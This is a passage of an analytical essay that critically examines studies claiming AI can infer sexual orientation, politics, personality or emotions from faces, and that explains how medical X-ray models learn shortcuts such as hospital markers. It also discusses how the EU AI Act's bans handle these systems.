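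This is good evidence that self-presentation carries enough information to explain the score for women. It doesn't prove that the model used that information, because the survey included no photos for the model to judge. Closely cropped photos also only partly show hair length. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give no comparable figure for men, and the model's score of 81% for them is harder to explain.

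### Blurred faces and backgrounds

In *A Replication Study*, a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, Leuner (2019) repeated the work with 20,910 photos from three dating sites and many countries. In a new test, Leuner shrank each face to five by five pixels and trained a model on the 25 colours.

| Model, with one photo per person | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Face network | 68% | 77% |
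| Positions of points on the face | 62% | 72% |
| 25 coloured squares | 63% | 72% |

The blurred images worked as well as the measurements of face shape. Their grid is too coarse to measure a nose or jaw, though it may show traces of a beard or of long hair at the sides. So a model can reach these scores without detailed information about facial structure. The result doesn't rule out a biological cause, because a difference in skin colour would still be visible after blurring, and the other two models may have used different cues.

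Leuner's remaining tests also leave the question open. The face network still scored 67% when equal shares of gay and straight men had facial hair, and it did equally well when equal shares wore glasses, so neither cue can explain the result on its own. Head angle correlated only weakly with orientation, at most 0.16. Leuner also ran the models on photos that the three critics had taken of themselves, each posing once in a stereotypically gay style and once in a straight one. All three models gave the same answer for both photos of each person. Leuner put the odds of this at 1 in 512, but that figure assumes that two photos of one person are independent. A model that responded to skin tone, or to the wall behind the person, would also have given matching answers.

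A bigger problem is that the photos of gay and straight people came mostly from different websites. Every photo of a straight person came from one site. About 90% of the photos Leuner downloaded of gay men, and 93% of those of lesbians, came from two other sites that cater only to gay men or only to lesbians. If the final selection kept those proportions, a model that recognized only the website would score about 95% on pairs, well above any score in the table. Leuner suggests that different sites may compress images differently, and that a model could detect this. Testing only photos from the first site, which had both gay and straight users, would have removed the problem.

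Dawei Wang's 2022 dissertation at Northwestern University, *Where Do We Come From?*, avoided this problem by using a single American site. Dawei Wang is not the Wang of the 2018 study. The sample had 5,124 men and 10,340 women, half of them gay, matched by age and number of photos. All of a person's photos went into either the training data or the test data. The face network scored 70% for women and 66% for men.

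Wang then measured 12 features that people can control or that change from photo to photo, such as smiling, glasses and the angle of the head. Together they gave scores of 61% for women and 55% for men, so they explain part of the result but leave much of it unexplained. Next, Wang covered the middle of each photo with larger and larger masks. The score fell but stayed above chance at all 29 sizes, including the largest, which left only a frame about two pixels wide.

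That frame can't show the shape of a nose, but in a close crop it may include hair or clothing as well as background. Some of Wang's figures for the masked photos must also be wrong, or measure something other than differences between people. For women, Wang reports an effect size of 2.3 when half of each photo is covered. This corresponds to a pair score of about 95%, but the score for the uncovered photos was only 70%.

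The brightness test is easier to interpret. Wang and Kosinski had noticed lighter skin in the composite face of gay men. Wang found that gay men's photos were brighter than straight men's in both the face and the background, by similar amounts. Lesbians' photos were darker than straight women's in both regions. Lighting, photo filters or the choice of location would explain this better than skin would. But orientation accounted for less than 1% of the variation in brightness.

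This work was published as *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), in the same journal as the 2018 study. In their *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang count it and Leuner's thesis as successful replications. That is fair for the scores, but neither study supports the hormone explanation. The outline of the face was among the least useful features in Leuner's data, though it had been among the most useful in Kosinski and Wang's.

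The two studies also matter because an anonymous team has questioned the original data. According to Gelman's blog post *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, the team shuffled the shared dataset, repeated the published selection procedure and got scores below 57%. Gelman hadn't checked the work. The researchers had removed some variables from the shared data and added a little noise to protect privacy, though a little noise shouldn't cause such a large drop. Even if the complaint is right, Dawei Wang's independent photos still gave 66% and 70%.

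Dating photos seem to carry information about sexual orientation, and some of it comes from self-presentation. How much comes from the face itself is unknown. The obvious test would use photos taken by researchers, with the same lighting, camera position and expression for everyone. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite studies in which human judges did no better than chance with such photos, but a computer might detect more. Researchers have run this test for political orientation with both human judges and computers.

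### Political orientation

*Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) began with self-chosen photos of 1,085,795 users of Facebook and a dating site in the United States, Canada and Britain. The method was almost the same as before, but with a newer face network. Given one liberal and one conservative from the American dating site, the model identified which was which 72% of the time. On Facebook it scored 73%, compared with 66% for a model that used the same people's answers to a 100-item personality questionnaire.

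Some of this accuracy came from demographics. On Facebook, 73% of the conservatives were white, compared with 55% of the liberals, and a face reveals ethnicity, age and gender fairly well. When Kosinski compared only pairs who matched on all three, the scores fell to between 65% and 71%, depending on the sample. The matching was rough because a computer had estimated these traits from the photos, and its age estimates correlated with stated ages at only 0.65. But matching on stated age and gender, and on ethnicity as labeled by a research assistant, gave a similar result on part of the Facebook sample.

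The effects of presentation were harder to remove. Head angle alone gave 58% accuracy and facial expression 57%. Together with glasses and facial hair, they gave 59%, far below the full model's 73%. Kosinski concluded that the model used many other features, but accepted that better measurements of expression, grooming and similar features might account for all of its accuracy. The background may contribute too. A later study, *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, used heat maps to show which parts of a photo influence such a network, and found informative areas both on and off the face.

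Kosinski, Poruz Khambatta and Yilun Wang therefore photographed 591 people in a laboratory for a 2024 article in *American Psychologist*. Participants took off their jewellery and make-up, pulled back their hair and looked straight at the camera without expression. The researchers also removed the effects of age, gender and ethnicity from the political orientation scores. The model's predictions correlated with those scores at 0.22, and human raters' predictions at 0.21. When the model could also use demographic information, the correlation rose to 0.31.

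A correlation of 0.22, or about 5% of the variance, looks much weaker than the earlier scores of 65% to 71% partly because the two studies chose people differently. The 2021 study left out centrists and people who didn't know their politics, about half of the dating site's users, while the laboratory study placed everyone on a scale. If political views and predictions follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.22 means that the model would correctly rank two people picked at random about 57% of the time. This would rise to 60% if one person came from the more liberal half and the other from the more conservative half, and to about 66% if they came from the most liberal and most conservative quarters.

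So we can't conclude from these figures that self-presentation produced most of the 2021 result. The laboratory model also had far fewer faces to learn from. The 2024 study is the best evidence in this literature that facial features themselves correlate with political orientation, though only weakly. These features need not be inborn. The researchers found that conservatives tended to have larger lower faces, which could partly reflect body weight. Weight varies with income, region and way of life, and washing off make-up doesn't remove those differences.

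Engelmann and Nissenbaum seem to have mixed up the two studies. They cite the 2024 article when they ask whether we should accept that a model works if it predicts party with 72% accuracy "based solely on facial morphology". But 72% is the main result of the 2021 study, in which people could smile, tilt their heads and wear glasses. It is also the share of pairs, each with one liberal and one conservative, in which the model correctly identified which was which. In a group split evenly between liberals and conservatives, a model with that score would classify about 66% of individuals correctly.

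The correction helps their argument because the evidence for reading politics from facial shape alone is weaker than they suggest. But it also makes their argument harder to defend, because their complaint about convenient data fits the 2021 photos much better than the laboratory ones. With the laboratory photos, Kosinski and colleagues removed the most obvious rival explanations and still found a correlation.

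### Personality and careers

Marius Guenzel and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to careers in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*. They used a model to estimate the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) of about 96,000 MBA graduates from their LinkedIn photos. These estimates helped predict the graduates' business school rank, pay, seniority and job changes. They correlated little with grades or test scores, but improved the predictions about as much as those did. Guenzel and colleagues suggest that photos may be harder to manipulate than questionnaires, but warn that using them in hiring could lead to discrimination.

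This is proxy hopping. Kachur and colleagues had trained the model in an earlier study, using photos from volunteers who also filled in a personality questionnaire. Its estimates correlated with the volunteers' answers at about 0.24 on average, enough to rank two people correctly 58% of the time. If a trait correlated with pay at 0.15, and the photos carried information about pay only through that trait, the photo estimate would correlate with pay at only 0.24 × 0.15 = 0.036. A clearly stronger link would suggest that the estimate contains something other than personality. The photo estimate matching grades at predicting pay doesn't prove that it does, because grades may not predict pay very well among MBA graduates either.

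Photos could predict careers for reasons other than personality. A good photographer costs money, and health and social class affect how people look. Employers may also prefer certain faces, so a photo could predict a career because recruiters and bosses reacted to the face, even if they misjudged the person. A company that screened applicants with a personality score based on photos would then repeat earlier employers' prejudices and mistake them for differences in personality.

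The claim that photos are hard to manipulate is also doubtful. Wang cites an experiment in which people chose more attractive-looking photos of themselves for a dating site and more competent-looking ones for a professional site. Wang also points out that Kachur and colleagues said they couldn't claim that facial shape explained all of their result. If applicants knew that an employer scored their photos, they could try several and send the one that scored best.

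### Exposure and harm

Kosinski argues that for privacy it matters relatively little whether a model uses permanent or temporary features, because few people could control their expression and head angle in every photo, even if they knew which habits gave them away. Wang suggests that self-presentation makes the threat worse, because blurring or covering the face isn't enough if the lighting and background also contain the information.

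Both points are right about people who post many photos of themselves. But the reason a model works also affects whom it can expose. Openly gay people may signal their orientation through their appearance, partly to attract the attention they want, as Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note. Someone who is hiding their orientation has good reason to avoid those signals. If the model depends on them, it will work best on people who have already stated their orientation on a dating profile and worst on the people whom exposure would harm most. If it depended on face shape, it would threaten both groups and also work on passport photos. Wang and Kosinski did test their model on Facebook photos of gay men, but those men were also open about their orientation.

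The distinction matters just as much for people a model misclassifies. Cues such as beards, glasses and make-up vary with fashion and between countries, so a model that learned them from American dating profiles might flag quite different people elsewhere. Leuner noted in 2018 that at least eight countries could punish homosexuality with death. Police there might consider the strict cut-off in the earlier example good enough, because 42% of the people it flags are gay, more than eight times the share in the population. Using it would expose 70 gay people and put 95 straight people under the same suspicion. If the cues didn't indicate sexual orientation in that country, nearly everyone flagged would be straight.

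The accuracy needed to cause harm depends on the use. A political campaign that sends the wrong advertisement to a third of its audience loses some money but may still gain votes overall, which is why Kosinski warns that even modest accuracy matters in elections. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use people's faces to deduce their politics or sexual orientation, whether or not the deductions are correct. Todorov has argued that merely talking about such tools as if they could work might encourage repressive governments to try them. A government that did so could arrest people based on a score no better than chance.

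## Emotions from faces, and the European ban

The AI Act also restricts software that infers emotions from faces, and doubts about the science were among the lawmakers' stated reasons. To build such software, developers need pictures of faces labelled with emotions. Some ask people to pose, for example by looking angry, and use the instruction as the label. Others collect existing pictures and pay annotators to pick an emotion for each from a short list, usually anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They then train a classifier to choose from the same list. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a long review of the evidence, mentions one such Microsoft service, since withdrawn, that gave a confidence score for each of eight categories.

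Classifiers commonly produce such scores by turning a raw score s for each category k into a share of a fixed total:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

The shares always add up to 1, so if "confused" isn't on the list, the model has to divide the total among the categories that are, and it may score a puzzled face as 80% angry. Annotators with a short list have the same problem. Barrett and colleagues describe experiments in which people called a scowling face "determined" or "puzzled" after hearing a story that suggested it. A longer list would only partly help, because some emotions, such as envy and regret, appear to have no distinctive expression, according to *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*.

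### Expressions and feelings

"Emotion recognition" can mean recognizing an expression, such as a scowl or a face that most viewers would call angry, or inferring a feeling, such as whether the person is angry. A model that learns from annotators' labels and then predicts their held-out labels correctly has passed a test of only the first task.

Software does the first task fairly well. Psychologists have a coding system that breaks expressions into small movements, such as lowering the brow. Barrett and colleagues report that on ideal laboratory pictures, software agreed with expert human coders about 99% of the time when the training and test pictures came from the same collection, and about 90% when they came from different ones. In a 2017 competition with everyday pictures, accuracy was below 83% and the F1 score below 0.65, though today's systems are probably better.

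The second task is hard even to test, because nobody has an objective measure of emotion to use as the label. When people are angry, the electrical conductance of their skin can rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers mostly rely on what participants say they feel, or assume that a sad film made them sad, so Barrett and colleagues advise readers of such studies to replace the word "accuracy" with "agreement".

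### How often people scowl when angry

Much of the review concerns how people's faces move when they feel an emotion. It relies heavily on a meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols of 76 studies and 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in only 22% of emotional episodes, with figures for single emotions ranging from 11% to 35%. The strength of the expression correlated with the measure of emotion at 0.31 on average, which accounts for about 10% of the variance. Lisa Feldman Barrett told The Times in *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019) that angry people scowl about 25% of the time. Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives 30% for adults in urban cultures.

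Imperfect labels explain some of this weakness. If people's reports correlated at 0.8 with their actual feelings, and the errors in those reports were unrelated to their faces, a correlation of 0.31 with the reports would mean a correlation of about 0.39 with the feelings, which is still weak.

An employer who uses the software has the opposite problem, because the employer sees the scowl and has to guess the feeling. How often a scowl means something else is largely unknown, since most studies don't report how often people scowl when they aren't angry. But it matters a great deal. Suppose an employee is angry 5% of the time and scowls for 30% of that time. If the same employee scowls for 10% of the remaining time, perhaps while concentrating, the chance that a given scowl means anger is

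(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.015 / 0.11 ≈ 14%

For half of the scowls to mean anger, the employee would have to scowl less than 1.6% of the time when they weren't angry.

Smiles have a similar problem. Psychologists have long regarded the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as a sign of real happiness. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 fighters in one and 25 of 119 in the other smiled this way. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

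People make the expected faces far more consistently when researchers ask them to pose. A model trained on posed pictures may therefore learn what people believe an angry face looks like. Even posed faces vary when the situation is described in detail. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* examines photographs of actors posing in response to detailed scenarios that covered 13 emotions. Only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately consistent and distinctive faces, and viewers judged the photographs differently when they also knew the scenario.

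Culture also affects how people interpret faces. Many people in Western countries see fear in a wide-eyed, gasping face, but Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see a threat. When Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania described faces in their own words, they called scowling faces angry 65% of the time, but they often called frowning, gasping and nose-wrinkling faces angry too. Barrett and colleagues found no systematic study of how people in small, remote societies move their own faces when they feel an emotion, so we know much less about whether expressions themselves vary there.

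### The case that faces reveal more

The review mainly tested whether a fixed set of movements goes with each of six emotions. A classifier can use any combination of movements, so the low figures for the standard scowl don't limit what it could infer. Dacher Keltner and other psychologists also think six categories are far too few, and have proposed more than 20 distinct expressions, some involving the voice or body as well as the face.

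*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), a study on their side, analysed 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 short videos, largely from North America, Europe and Japan. Its labels were people's reports of their own feelings, so it addresses the second task. Facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of feeling and had largely the same meaning across these cultures, though many expressions were subtler in Japan.

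The most impressive predictions were for the average reaction to each video, and individuals differed enormously. Averaging can make a weak relationship look very strong. Suppose that which video people watch explains 20% of the variation in their faces and 20% of the variation in their feelings, and that the rest of the variation in one is unrelated to the rest in the other. One person's face would then correlate with that person's feelings at only 0.2. If we average 20 people per video, roughly the number in this study, the correlation becomes

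0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/20) ≈ 0.83

The true correlation for individuals may be higher than in this example, because some differences between people's faces reflected real differences in what they felt. But the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a film studio could learn a lot from the average faces of a test audience even though a manager could learn very little from watching one employee.

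*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found that 21 of 28 dimensions of facial expression had very similar meanings to viewers in different cultures. This seriously challenges the idea that people learn to read faces in entirely different ways, but viewers can agree about a face and still be wrong about what the person feels.

Recent papers haven't settled the dispute. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* (2025) argues that the number of emotions researchers find depends heavily on their methods. The creators of a set of 2,185 videos, apparently the same ones, collected them by searching for keywords related to 34 emotions chosen in advance. Barrett has suggested that their statistical method also favours such categories. This criticism applies more to the count of emotions than to the finding that faces predict some of them. *Faking It Isn’t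 Making It* (2025) agrees with the 2019 review. It describes the link between feelings and faces as better than chance but weak and variable, and calls for more research on spontaneous expressions.

Multimodal models, which process images, sound and text together, could overcome part of the problem because they can take the situation into account. Barrett and colleagues thought that combining many measurements of the same person in different situations might work where faces alone do not. But a model that processes a video of someone opening a rejection letter can predict disappointment without using the person's face. A good test would compare the model's answers with people's own reports of what they felt, once with the faces visible and once with them hidden.

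### What the AI Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(f) of the Act bans the sale and use of AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act, lists three shortcomings of these systems. Barrett and colleagues had identified the same three in the research, and each corresponds to a way a model can fail to capture a construct.

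| Shortcoming | In the case of anger | How the fit fails |
|---|---|---|
| Limited reliability | Angry people often don't scowl | The input contains too little information about the construct |
| Lack of specificity | People also scowl when they are puzzled or concentrating | The model lacks discriminant validity |
| Limited generalisability | A face can mean something else in another situation or culture | The model has a large context gap |

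Barrett and colleagues had a fourth criterion, validity, which requires evidence that the person really is in the emotional state. They set it aside because studies almost never address it, and the recital's three shortcomings don't include it either. Because of this label gap, a model trained on annotators' labels from 50 countries could give consistent, specific results in all of them and still predict only what viewers think a face means.

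Under recital 18 of the Act, software that only detects an obvious expression, such as a smile, isn't an emotion recognition system unless someone uses the result to infer an emotion.

Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that categorize individuals by their biometric data, such as facial images, to infer their race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. It doesn't cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or categorizing biometric data in law enforcement. Health isn't on the list, so this ban wouldn't stop a company from classifying people as depressed from their faces. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so researchers could still repeat the studies that inferred sexual orientation from faces.

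The European Commission published guidelines on these bans on 4 February 2025. They are not binding (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). They favour a narrow reading of the bans, partly because breaking them carries the Act's highest penalties, according to Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines*. The law firm CMS lists some of the Commission's examples in *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*. A college can't use emotion recognition in admission tests, but a call centre may track its customers' emotions from their voices. The ban also doesn't cover systems that detect pain or fatigue, such as those that monitor pilots.

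The Commission also excludes systems that infer emotions from written text, because text isn't biometric data. The Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system" covers only systems that use biometric data, but the ban in Article 5(1)(f) doesn't use that term or mention biometric data. A court could therefore read the ban more broadly than the Commission does.

The 2026 amendments took effect on 27 July. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows no change to either ban. The amendments added two others, on sexual images of real people made without their consent and on child sexual abuse material. They also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as Paul, Weiss explain in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. High-risk systems include emotion recognition outside the banned settings. Until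 December 2027, a call centre that tracks its customers' emotions mainly has to tell them so under the Act's transparency rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system outside the bans may still be unlawful under other laws, such as the GDPR.

### Whether the ban makes sense

Doubts about validity can't explain where the ban applies. If software can't tell when employees are angry, it can't tell when customers are angry either, yet a call centre may use it on customers. The medical and safety exceptions are even harder to justify on grounds of validity, because mistakes in those uses could be more dangerous. Lawmakers who cared only about validity would have required companies to prove that their systems work before selling them for any purpose.

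The lawmakers' other reasons help explain the ban's limits. Recital 44 also refers to the imbalance of power at work and in education, where people can't easily refuse to be monitored. EPALE, the EU's online platform for adult education, reports that the Commission considers the technology intrusive and potentially discriminatory, and is concerned about people's privacy, dignity and freedom of thought.

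Still, doubts about validity strengthen the case for a ban in these settings. If the software wrongly marks an employee as hostile, the employee cannot prove otherwise, because no objective test of anger exists. A regulator judging each product separately would have the same difficulty and would depend on the seller's test results.

The ban probably also prevents some useful measurements. A lecturer might want to know only how frustrated 200 students were on average during a difficult lecture, which software might estimate fairly well from their faces. But if the software inferred each student's frustration to calculate the average, it would probably be illegal, even if the lecturer never saw the individual results.

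If accuracy improves, the ban will still apply, because Article 5 contains no accuracy threshold. The scientific objections would lose their force, but the objection about intrusion would become stronger. An employer with a perfect system would know which employees resented a new policy, however politely they behaved. Greater accuracy would also strengthen the case for the ban on inferring sexual orientation, since a more accurate model would expose more people who want to keep it private.

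The emotion ban already partly follows the approach Engelmann and Nissenbaum want for privacy law, because it depends on where the inference is made as well as on the type of information. Such a rule can still be justified if the technology becomes much more accurate, but lawmakers would then have to defend it on grounds of privacy and power alone. Better accuracy would also strengthen the case for the medical and safety exceptions, which currently allow the technology where people most need it to be right.

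## Diet and disease from X-rays

Emotion software is hard to check because nobody has an objective sign of anger to compare its output with. Models that read X-rays should be easier to check, since radiologists know what many diseases look like in them. In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained a neural network to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, although radiologists know of no sign of either habit in a knee X-ray. They published the result in *Scientific Reports* as a warning to other researchers.

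### Beans and beer

The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study that enrolled 4,796 Americans aged 45 to 80 at four centres and followed them over several years. The labels came from diet surveys the participants had filled in. Medical Economics (2024) reports a sample of over 25,000 X-rays, while Ocean State Media's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be double edged sword in medical research* gives 5,000. The smaller number is probably the number of participants, many of whom had several X-rays.

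The network's AUC was 0.63 for avoiding refried beans and 0.73 for avoiding beer. The same kind of network could also learn to recognize the clinic, the manufacturer of the X-ray machine, and the patient's sex and race. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, it could even learn the year of the X-ray. These features can link an X-ray to diet indirectly, because eating habits differ between regions, between men and women, and between ethnic groups. Clinics use different equipment and markers, so an X-ray carries traces of where it was taken. During training, the network picks up any feature that correlates with the survey answers, whatever the reason. The held-out X-rays come from the same four centres, so these correlations also hold in the test.

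Weak connections can produce scores like these. Suppose half of the participants are women, and 60% of the women and 30% of the men avoid beer. A network that recognized only sex would have an AUC of about 0.65. Now suppose avoiding beer is also more common at half of the clinics, so that 70% of women avoid it at those clinics and 50% at the others, compared with 40% and 20% of men. A network that recognized both sex and clinic would reach about 0.70.

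The main problem here is the input rather than the labels. People who report that they never drink beer are mostly right, so the survey measures diet much more directly than an online questionnaire measures depression.

Hill and his colleagues had little success removing the misleading information. When they stopped the network from learning one cue, it learned another that it had not used before. In the invented example, hiding the clinic would likewise lower the AUC only from 0.70 to 0.65.

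They call the result a warning because a less absurd prediction could easily have passed for a discovery. Hill told Ocean State Media that people assume such an association must come from the patient's physiology. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction, may not correct this assumption. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an article on how language distorts our thinking about AI, notes that the bean predictions came with spurious saliency maps. A researcher who saw part of the knee highlighted might start looking for an effect of beans on cartilage.

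Dartmouth Health states that the predictions have no medical basis. That may be slightly too strong for beer, because drinking can affect body weight, which affects the soft tissue around the knee. But a network that used weight would also flag people who had gained it in other ways, so the X-ray still wouldn't be a good test of beer drinking.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Pneumonia does leave signs in a chest X-ray, usually cloudy areas in the lungs, although doctors also need the patient's symptoms to diagnose it. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a model trained at one hospital system would work at another. The study used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The table shows the AUC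 for each combination of training and test data, always on patients held out from training.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at a single site did worse at each other's hospitals. The network trained on both sites scored 0.931 on the combined test, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when Zech and colleagues tested the two sites separately.

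In the data, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had the pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. As a result, roughly 73% of the pairs used to compute the AUC in the combined test consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets all of those pairs right. Zech and colleagues found that this ranking, which ignores the patients' lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861.

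They then trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Heat maps showed that it relied heavily on the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left or right. Covering the tokens wouldn't have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image each contained enough information to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

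The problem also occurs within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers later realized that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

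To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the inflated scores, the researchers built training sets that differed only in those rates. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The rise is more certain than the fall, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and its scores are uncertain by about 0.09 either way.

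The experiment also shows that the networks had learned something about pneumonia, since the balanced one worked about equally well in Indiana. In the table, the network trained on data from both hospitals scored best in Indiana. Pooling the data seems to have hurt the test's reliability more than the network's performance.

Part of the difference between hospitals came from the labels. Software had extracted them from radiologists' reports, and at Mount Sinai it counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

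### COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, many teams trained COVID-19 detectors on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to see what they learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020). The infected patients' X-rays came from a collection of 408 images, mostly cropped from scientific publications, and the uninfected patients' X-rays came from the NIH.

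The networks did very well on new images from these sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. If that means half of their advantage over guessing, an AUC close to 1 would fall to about 0.75. Networks trained on the Spanish images likewise did worse on images from the first sources, even though the infected and uninfected Spanish patients came from the same region. Simpler networks did no better. The gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so differences in the labels didn't explain it.

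To find the cues, the researchers first used saliency maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but often also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows, the edges of the image or the diaphragm. Next, they trained image-generating networks to make an uninfected patient's X-ray resemble an infected patient's, and the reverse. These networks changed how cloudy the lungs were, as a radiologist would expect, but also altered the markers and borders.

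Finally, the researchers edited X-rays by hand. Swapping the markers between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's divided the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 280 for the infected patient and multiplied them by about a million for the uninfected one. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top corners of the same image multiplied the odds by about 700. Random patches of the same size had much less effect. These edits are stronger evidence than a saliency map because they show that changing the cue changes the model's prediction.

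The Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, wrote that the models ignored clinically significant signs. But DeGrave and colleagues themselves attributed a minority of the models' performance to real signs of the disease.

Other researchers got more consistent results. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from the network's own hospital system, and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside collections. The network caught only about half of the infected patients, too few to replace a swab test, but its scores make it likely that a network could learn real signs of COVID-19 from an X-ray. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a later check for shortcuts, supports this. It found differences in sharpness and contrast between infected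 and uninfected patients' images in COVIDx, a popular dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but not in those three outside collections.

Even so, a good score at a new hospital doesn't prove that a network has learned to recognize the disease. DeGrave and colleagues point out that even at new hospitals, networks can recognize a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam passed from front to back. If either is correlated with COVID-19 everywhere, a network that relies on it will pass an external test. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that recognized the tube might work at every hospital, but only for patients whose doctors already knew about the collapsed lung.

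### Recent models at new hospitals

The networks in these studies are now old, but newer models often have the same problem. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared several networks on four public collections. The best AUC on held-out data from the same collection ranged from 0.848 to 0.944, and performance dropped on the other collections. The drop was largest in the AUPRC, which summarizes precision and recall across all cut-offs. It fell by more than 0.5 for every network trained on PadChest, a Spanish collection, and tested on either of two American ones. Differences in how common the diseases were, rather than shortcuts, may explain some of the drop.

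*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) found the same pattern in screening for tuberculosis. A standard network was nearly perfect on held-out images from the source of its training data and much worse on two outside groups of patients. Foundation models are harder to test this way. Developers pretrain them on very large collections, so it may be impossible to find a hospital whose images they were not trained on. One model in the study had already trained on a collection that would otherwise have served as an outside test, and for others there was no record of whether they had.

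Models don't always score lower on images from another hospital. In the *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition on rare findings in chest X-rays, every method did better on the outside hospital's images than on those from the main source. But there were only 79 outside images, with a different mix of diseases, and the organizers warn against concluding that the problem is solved.

Hospitals can often improve a model's performance by training it further on their own patients' data. According to *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), an earlier study in Thailand found that this closed much of the performance gap. *nnFoundation* (2026), which introduces pretrained models for three-dimensional scans, reports that pretraining helped at all of its partner institutions, especially those with little data. However, local training can also teach a model shortcuts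 specific to that hospital, and testing on held-out data from the same hospital wouldn't expose them.

### Removing a known shortcut

A lower score at a new hospital could reflect different equipment, patients or labels, so it doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut. Removing the shortcut and testing again is more informative. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, did this for fluid around the lungs. They selected training X-rays so that 95% showed either a man with fluid or a woman without it. A network trained on these had an AUC of 0.79 on ordinary test images, but 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, when they reversed the link between sex and fluid.

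They then corrected the imbalance by showing the network the rare combinations more often, which raised the scores to 0.88 and 0.84. Adding a penalty that kept information about sex separate from information about fluid gave 0.88 and 0.85, so nearly all the improvement came from the simple correction. But all the images came from the same collection, and Müller and Berens knew which shortcut to correct because they had strengthened it themselves.

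*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes a way to correct for shortcuts such as chest tubes without retraining the main part of the network. A network that relies on the tube overestimates the probability of disease in patients who have one and underestimates it in the rest. Developers can correct the predictions for each group as if the disease were equally common in both, but they still need to know which patients have a tube.

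In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied a less noticeable shortcut, in which a model uses one disease as a sign of another. Their tool, also called RoentMod, edits a real X-ray to add a disease. When they added a single disease to healthy patients' X-rays, existing models raised their predictions for other diseases too. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the prediction for a hernia. Ark+, the least affected foundation model, still treated a lung mass as a sign of every other disease they tested.

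Some of these extra predictions may have been correct, because radiologists who checked the edited images often saw an enlarged heart that RoentMod hadn't been prompted to add, but that can't easily explain the hernia predictions.

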